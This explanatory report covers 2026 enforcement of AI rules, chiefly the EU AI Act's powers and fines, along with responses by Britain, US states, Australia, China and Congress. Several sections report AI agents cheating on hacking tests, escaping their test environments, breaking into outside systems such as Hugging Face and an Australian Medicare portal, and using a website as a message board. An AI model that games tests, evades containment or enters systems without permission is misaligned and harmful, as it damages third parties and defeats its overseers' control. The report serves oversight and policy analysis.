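Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to document how the models work, share information with companies that build on them, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Article 55 adds heavier duties for a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, which the Act defines mainly by training compute. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release, or use, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

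A risk is *systemic* if it is specific to the abilities of the most capable models, can spread on a large scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the number of people using the model or from its effects on matters such as health and public security. This definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, includes reasonably foreseeable harm, so a developer can break the law before any harm occurs.

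The duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions special rules for models already on the market by then, whose developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time applies to Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, but not to Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching the duties during the first year.

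### From an alert to a fine

Five articles of the Act, all on the European Commission's website, set out what can happen to a developer. Under *Article 90*, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the panel, and a simple majority can issue an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission may investigate after an alert but does not have to, and it can also investigate without one.

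It usually makes sense for the Commission to start by asking questions. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for its safety documents and any other information needed to judge whether the developer is following the law. The letter must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Although the Act calls this a request, the company has to reply.

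If the answers are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it has no complaint about the developer's paperwork. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows the Commission, when evaluating a model, to demand its weights, access to the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators did, which keeps the tests secret. The NSA also keeps its benchmark secret in the American reviews, but unlike those reviews, the European evaluations are compulsory.

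*Article 93* contains the strongest measures:

- The Commission can tell a developer to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which makes foreign developers appoint a representative in the EU.
- It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one.
- It can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

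Only the middle power depends on an evaluation. A recall just has to be "necessary and appropriate", but the Commission would probably want an evaluation first, because EU courts can overturn a measure that is out of proportion to the danger.

Before it uses any of these powers, the AI Office can hold a *structured dialogue* with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action. New Zealand's workplace regulator accepts similar promises, called enforceable undertakings. If the developer breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

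The implementing regulation also allows faster *interim measures* when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can then keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the developer appears to have broken the law. The Commission needs at least this apparent breach, whereas a British inspector can prohibit an activity that is dangerous but legal. A developer might challenge the power in court, because the Commission's task under the Act was only to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

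Finally, *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, answers a request falsely, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum depends on the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% × turnover

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with €100 million in turnover, the maximum would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

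The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting any time in court. A developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

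### The July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they escaped the test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the two models involved, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, were trying to cheat on the test. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software, in May.

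The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach that month and later added that more than 700 agents had escaped its internal controls during the tests. On 1 October, more than two months after the first disclosure, it said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

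Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Faisal reports that the company found three escapes, about one for every 47,000 runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the partner and the three organisations on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the public learned of the breaches on 31 July.

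Both companies also informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission could not compel either company to answer until two days later.

### From questions to possible cases

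The Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández had reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. The Commission announced a larger team that summer and can also hire outside experts, but it still has few people to examine models that thousands of engineers have built.

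It therefore needs other people to report problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build products on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. The second could be particularly useful because these businesses use the models every day and may notice a change before officials do.

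In late August the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that most requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were.

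Days later, on 5 September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had been using DseWiki, a German-language website, as a message board. The Commission said it had received an incident report and was looking into it, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). But its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The timing matters because the law requires a report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the problem for weeks.

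On 11 September, Regnier told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier was describing what the law allows, and did not say the Commission was considering recalling any particular model. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency had obtained access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

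On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July breaches. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The same day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules, but did not name the companies. Five days earlier she had told the scientific panel that the requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models.

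The Commission is preparing to open formal cases in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. Officially, the Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

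The Commission can already demand information and evaluate models without opening a formal case, so a case would mainly be a step towards a fine. The Commission would also have to explain why the Act applies to a test. Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Lawyers told Euronews that the July tests might therefore be outside the Commission's powers.

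Commission officials take what Faisal calls an effect-based view, in which the exemption stops covering a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This is sensible as policy, because the exemption lets researchers experiment without filling in forms for a product that may never exist, and such experiments do not require breaking into someone else's computers. But the text of the exemption depends on when the activity takes place and does not mention effects.

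The last sentence of Article 2(8) may help the Commission, because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an agent loose on the internet is certainly operating in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic can answer that they had not planned any such trial.

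A stronger argument is that Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's *development*. Another provision requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen long before release. These rules would make little sense if the Act did not cover unreleased models at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, saying that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

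The companies can reply that Article 55 makes a developer look back at how it built a model once it decides to sell it, and that no duty exists for a model it never sells. That reading works better for some of the models than for others:

- OpenAI's Sol was its flagship. If it was already on sale in the EU when the test ran, the test did not come before its release, and the exemption does not apply.
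- The same goes for Claude Opus 4.7 if Anthropic tested it after its release.
- Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Only approved American organisations could use it in early July, but it shares an underlying model with the public Fable 5.
- Anthropic's unreleased model has the best claim to the exemption.

Under the Commission's 2024 guidance, a developer that builds a model into its own AI system can sometimes avoid the rules if it uses the model purely for internal processes, but this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that keeps its most powerful model for its own engineers may therefore still have to follow the Act. It is less clear that testing a model counts as using it in this sense.

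If these arguments are as evenly balanced as they seem, the Commission would do best to begin with released models. It could show that a developer had failed to assess the risk that a model Europeans were already using would escape, and leave the status of unreleased models for a later case. The question of unreleased models is more important, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released yet.

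Timing is another obstacle, because the breaches happened after Article 55 took effect but shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission cannot punish them for conduct that carried no fine at the time, since EU law forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected. An incomplete answer to the October requests would be even easier to punish, as in the Cruise case.

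### Whether the hacks were serious incidents

Even if the Act covers the tests, the companies had to report the breaches only if they were *serious incidents*. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
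- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nobody appears to have been hurt in the July breaches. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but a break-in that its engineers can repair is not irreversible. The third result might apply if the agents obtained Europeans' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The theft of four private repositories could count as harm to property, but the Commission would have to show that the harm was serious. On this definition alone, both companies can reasonably argue that they had nothing to report.

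Their position is weaker under the code of practice for general-purpose models, which both companies signed in 2025. The code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, and normally gives them five days after learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. The code is voluntary, but Article 55 lets developers use it to show that they comply with the law, and they can hardly do that while ignoring one of its deadlines. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

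OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents, so the dispute may be mainly about how quickly and fully they reported them. Regnier hinted at this in September when he said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what a company intends to do. Sending a report does not mean a company admits that the law required one.

The European definition is still somewhat broader than those in the American state laws because it covers serious property damage well below California's $1 billion threshold, but it is also based mainly on the harm an incident caused.

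### What a recall could achieve

If the Commission recalled a model that runs on its developer's own computers, the developer would block users in the EU but keep the model available elsewhere, much as with Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT. European businesses that built products on the model would have to switch quickly to another one. The Commission could reduce this damage by restricting the model instead. Cornelißen suggests that a restriction could remove only certain versions or functions, so Europeans might keep a chatbot but lose its ability to act as an agent.

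Open-weight models would be much harder to restrict. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* shows that the Act's definition of making a model available includes supplying it free of charge in the course of business, so the Commission could order a company to stop offering a free download. But it could not retrieve existing copies, which people modify and share under new names, often outside Europe. Article 93 applies to a model's provider, so an order would not automatically bind others who had a copy.

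The Act does not make clear what a developer would have to do if ordered to recall a model. It defines *recall* only for AI systems, as a measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider or its removal from service. If the Commission applied the same idea to a model, a developer might comply by taking down the download page, asking other websites to delete their copies and warning the customers it knew about, even if thousands of working copies remained. For a dangerous open-weight model, the Commission's power to block the release through interim measures would be far more useful than its power to order a recall afterwards, but officials would have to learn about the danger before the release.

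A recall would not have prevented the July breaches either. The agents escaped during tests, and a company can keep testing a model it no longer sells in Europe. Binding commitments about how developers isolate their tests and how soon they report an escape would address the cause more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic might offer such commitments even if they think the Act does not cover their tests, because a long case could end with a fine of 3% of their turnover and the loss of access to European customers.

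## 2026: how US states, Australia, Britain and China responded

Few governments have a law like the EU's AI Act. When AI products caused problems in 2026, most authorities had to use laws on social media, consumer protection or privacy, which cover only part of what a chatbot does. China is the main exception, because it has had rules specifically for generative AI since 2023.

### Grok's sexualised images

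Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs. If they posted a picture of a woman and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, Grok would publish the result as a reply. Some of the pictures showed children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, an average of more than 8,000 an hour.

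Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already demanded safeguards and objected that X relied mainly on users to report bad images. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. It then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. By 15 January, X said it had added safeguards for all users. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February but reserved the right to block Grok again.

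California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January. Two days later, he sent xAI, the company that makes Grok, a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop conduct he considered illegal. Bonta gave xAI five days to show what it was doing about the images, but he would have had to sue to force it to act.

The European Commission was the last of these authorities to open a case. It did so on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. IT-Online reports that the Commission had already asked X about Grok in September 2025, partly because of Grok's antisemitic posts, and had fined X €120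 million that December for other breaches.

| Authority | Main action | Did it bind the company? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | Yes | Access restored on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia | Block, 11 January | Yes | Access restored on 23 January |
| Ofcom (Britain) | Investigation, 12 January | Only its requests for information | No finding by mid-October |
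| California | Cease-and-desist letter, 16 January | No | A lawsuit would be necessary to enforce it |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | Not by itself | It can end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The two blocks ended quickly because officials wanted a fix and did not have to make detailed findings about the company's conduct. But the fix was incomplete, as Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images, even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A government that lifts a block because of a company's promises needs a way to check afterwards whether the company has kept them.

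### British powers over chatbots

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, as Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* reported. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023.

The Act mainly covers search services, pornography sites and services on which users share content with each other. It covers Grok's replies on X because other users can see them. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot is outside the Act if it talks only to one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok app over the creation of illegal images, even though the app could produce the same kind of images as Grok on X. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI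 over age checks.

Other laws cover some of the gap. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, but that offence is aimed mainly at the person who types the request. Later that month the government said it would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, has opened its own investigation of X and xAI. Like Italy's regulator in the ChatGPT case, it can examine how xAI developed Grok as well as how people use it.

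In its investigation of X, Ofcom sent the company legally binding requests for information. Its researchers also tested X and Grok in February and March (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If it thinks X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider the company's reply before it decides.

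By then Ofcom had also narrowed the investigation to illegal images. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside the parts about children's exposure to harmful content without making a finding on them.

If X loses, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it. But in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety concedes that this process is not particularly speedy (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can apply only while the company is still breaking the law, and even a temporary order requires almost as much evidence as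 a permanent one.

Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a company to act in urgent cases. Factory inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive have had a similar power since 1974. The best argument for keeping judges involved is that blocking a social network silences millions of people who did nothing wrong. That argument is much weaker against an order to switch off one image-editing function for a few weeks, which would probably have been enough in January.

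Ofcom also has trouble collecting its fines. By October it had imposed 31 fines under the Act on 11 companies, totalling over £7 million. Only two companies had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the fines went to small overseas services. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay, since they usually have British assets that Ofcom can pursue.

None of this would help much with a model that could design a pathogen or break into a bank. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to find such abilities, and it tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June. But it is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers of its own. It can advise ministers and publish results, but it can test only the models that developers agree to share, and it cannot delay a release or fine anyone. Before the 2024 election, the Labour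 Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but a year and a half after winning, its government had not introduced a bill. The Lords inquiry that Griffiths was answering concerns online safety, so it is unlikely to lead to such rules.

### Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development

In September Florida asked a judge for something no British regulator can order, a halt to a developer's work on new models.

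In April, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). On 1 June he filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

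The suit relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. It accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, failing to warn people of its dangers and creating a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms the community. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The complaint says that the free version of ChatGPT did not verify users' ages.

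OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida asked for it to be returned to state court (Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The court agreed in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported the court's finding that state consumer claims do not fall under its jurisdiction merely because they involve a breach of federal law. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims.

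On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a *temporary injunction*, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what the order would do:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without safeguards such as a parent's consent;
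- stop it from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- limit ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of "I", and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

The motion relied heavily on the escapes of OpenAI's agents, including the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved. Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

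Uthmeier also cited OpenAI's own statements against it. The company had called for government rules and had just paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he argued in the motion. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

OpenAI has a point, since a company can favour a rule for everyone and still oppose an order that lets its competitors continue. The state could present OpenAI's voluntary pause as an admission that the models are dangerous, while OpenAI could argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary.

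The requests about children and advertising fit consumer law fairly well, but the request to halt development does not. The organisations that OpenAI's agents hacked were mostly outside Florida, and they were not complaining about a product they had bought. The state can argue that OpenAI deceived its customers by calling its products safe while its agents kept escaping, but the usual remedy for a false claim is an order to stop making it. A judge would also have to specify which guardrails were enough and who would check them, because OpenAI could be held in contempt for violating the order. The court could sensibly grant the narrower requests and refuse the broad one.

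In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation.

### Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom

Florida had to stretch a consumer law because, like most states, it has no law for stopping a dangerous model. California's SB 53 does not let the state stop one either. In September Governor Gavin Newsom set up a working group and gave it two months to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. One of its questions was whether developers should be required to have a way to shut down their models.

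Anthropic answered in a letter dated 15 October. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal. Independent evaluators would report serious risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if he or she saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The judge could stop the developer from releasing the model, using it internally or working on it further.

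The last two powers would let a judge stop the kind of internal test from which agents escaped in July.

Anthropic had obvious reasons to prefer a judge. In June the Commerce Department gave the company hours to comply with an order, and Anthropic says it never saw the evidence for that order in writing. In court, officials would have to present their evidence and Anthropic could answer it. If the company's account of the Fable 5 flaw is right, a judge would probably have found no near-term risk of catastrophe and refused the order. A standard that leads to that result may be too demanding, because officials often have to act when they can show that a danger is plausible but not yet how large it is. Judges also have little experience evaluating tests of AI models.

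The letter also proposed that outside auditors work inside the leading companies and that large developers publish risk reports at least every six months. Developers would pay into a state-run fund, so that no auditor depended on a fee from the company it was checking. Under Illinois' new law, by contrast, the developer hires its own auditor.

Anthropic agreed that every leading company should be able to shut down its models quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort. It also wanted smaller measures, such as stopping one agent or cutting off one customer. These would be more useful in most incidents, because a company will hesitate to disconnect millions of customers over one misbehaving agent.

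OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October. It supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but did not support court orders to block risky models. The two companies disagree about this proposal, the only one that would let the state overrule them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any new law will largely depend on his successor and the legislature.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

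Governments can also struggle to find out that something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government heard about it in September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI had known for a month before it emailed a general public inbox.

The Australian magazine Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

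Companies often wait because they do not want to report something wrong. American car regulators dealt with this by requiring companies to report crashes before verifying the details. The choice of inbox is harder to excuse, since Australia's national cyber security centre takes reports at any hour.

Australia's main rules on reporting data breaches and attacks on infrastructure would not have solved the problem, because they generally put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data are affected. In this case that organisation could not report the intrusion because it had not noticed it, although the developer knew. A useful rule would require a developer to notify the owner of any system that its agent enters without permission, whether or not the agent takes personal data. That rule would not have prevented the earlier delay, because the timing suggests that OpenAI took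 about two months to notice what its agent had done.

The breach came at an awkward time for the Australian government, which had proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024 but chose in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. Information Age reported that by November 2026 the government was planning a tougher approach.

### China's registration system

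China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require any service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before the public can use it. In practice, this requirement covers general chatbots.

A developer first tests its model against a national standard, then submits the results and details of its training data to the regulator's local office, which does its own checks. The standard contains actual pass marks:

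- The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it ought to answer.

The last rule keeps a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. Chinese companies know the required scores in advance and can train for them, while the benchmark for American developers is secret.

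This is formally a filing system, but it works much like prior approval because companies normally wait for registration before they launch. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

The CAC also has strong powers after a service launches. A company that finds illegal output must stop producing it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Officials can make the company explain its training data and algorithms. They can issue a warning or order a correction by a deadline, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products.

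Much of this effort goes into political control. The first category of risk in the standard includes content that threatens the state or violates "core socialist values". A chatbot could meet the standard and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 measures also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, officials would have to use other laws, such as those on cybersecurity.

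On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover training and internal tests, which the 2023 measures mostly leave out. But the government had also listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan.

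## The bills before Congress and the dispute over prior approval

No U.S. federal law lets officials block an AI model solely because it is dangerous, so the Commerce Department turned to export controls in June. Four proposals in Congress would give officials that power. They differ mainly over whether developers should need approval before releasing a powerful model or be free to release it unless the government stops them.

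### The four proposals

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had recently revised. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

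**The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the department's testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require humans to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue. The outline published by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes civil penalties, due process and an emergency power to stop models that pose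 "a serious and immediate danger".

That emergency power would be available almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

**The MONITOR Act** would be a true licensing law, under which a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator had approved it. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law, though the administration denies having a licensing system.

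**The FRONTIER Act** has the fewest requirements of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan first introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the July version had three tiers, each of which added to the duties of the one below:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
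- A *large* developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to assess continuously whether it was controlling catastrophic risks.

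A start-up with billions from investors but almost no sales would therefore stay in the bottom tier, with no outside verifier. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to developers that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The July version was stronger on incidents because, unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois, it counted the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day each.

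The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

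| Bill | Who tests models | Does a release need approval? | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Emergency order, almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes | By refusing approval |
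| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No | Emergency order; in the July version, for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Testing is not the main safeguard | Approval would not make a banned system legal | By enforcing the ban and the pause |

### One dangerous model under each bill

Suppose each bill becomes law on 1 July 2027. In early September a very large developer finishes a model and finds that it can break into the control systems of electricity companies with little human help. The company still plans to release it in three weeks.

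Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order the company to halt, but most of the other measures would not start until January 2029. If those include the evaluators, the government could stop models well before it had a reliable way to identify which ones to stop, and the Secretary might never hear of the test result unless the company volunteered it.

Once licensing had begun under the MONITOR Act, officials could block a model's release by withholding approval, without having to show that an attack was imminent. But a rule about release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during internal tests.

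The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model's development, release and internal use. The process would run as follows:

1. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. In this example there would probably be no licensed verifier yet, because the regulator would have 180 days, until late December, to write the rules for them. The Secretary would have to learn of the danger in some other way.
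2. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. An order issued on 10 September would expire on 25 October.
3. A final order would need a written finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If it began when the first order expired, it would last until 23 January. The Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding.
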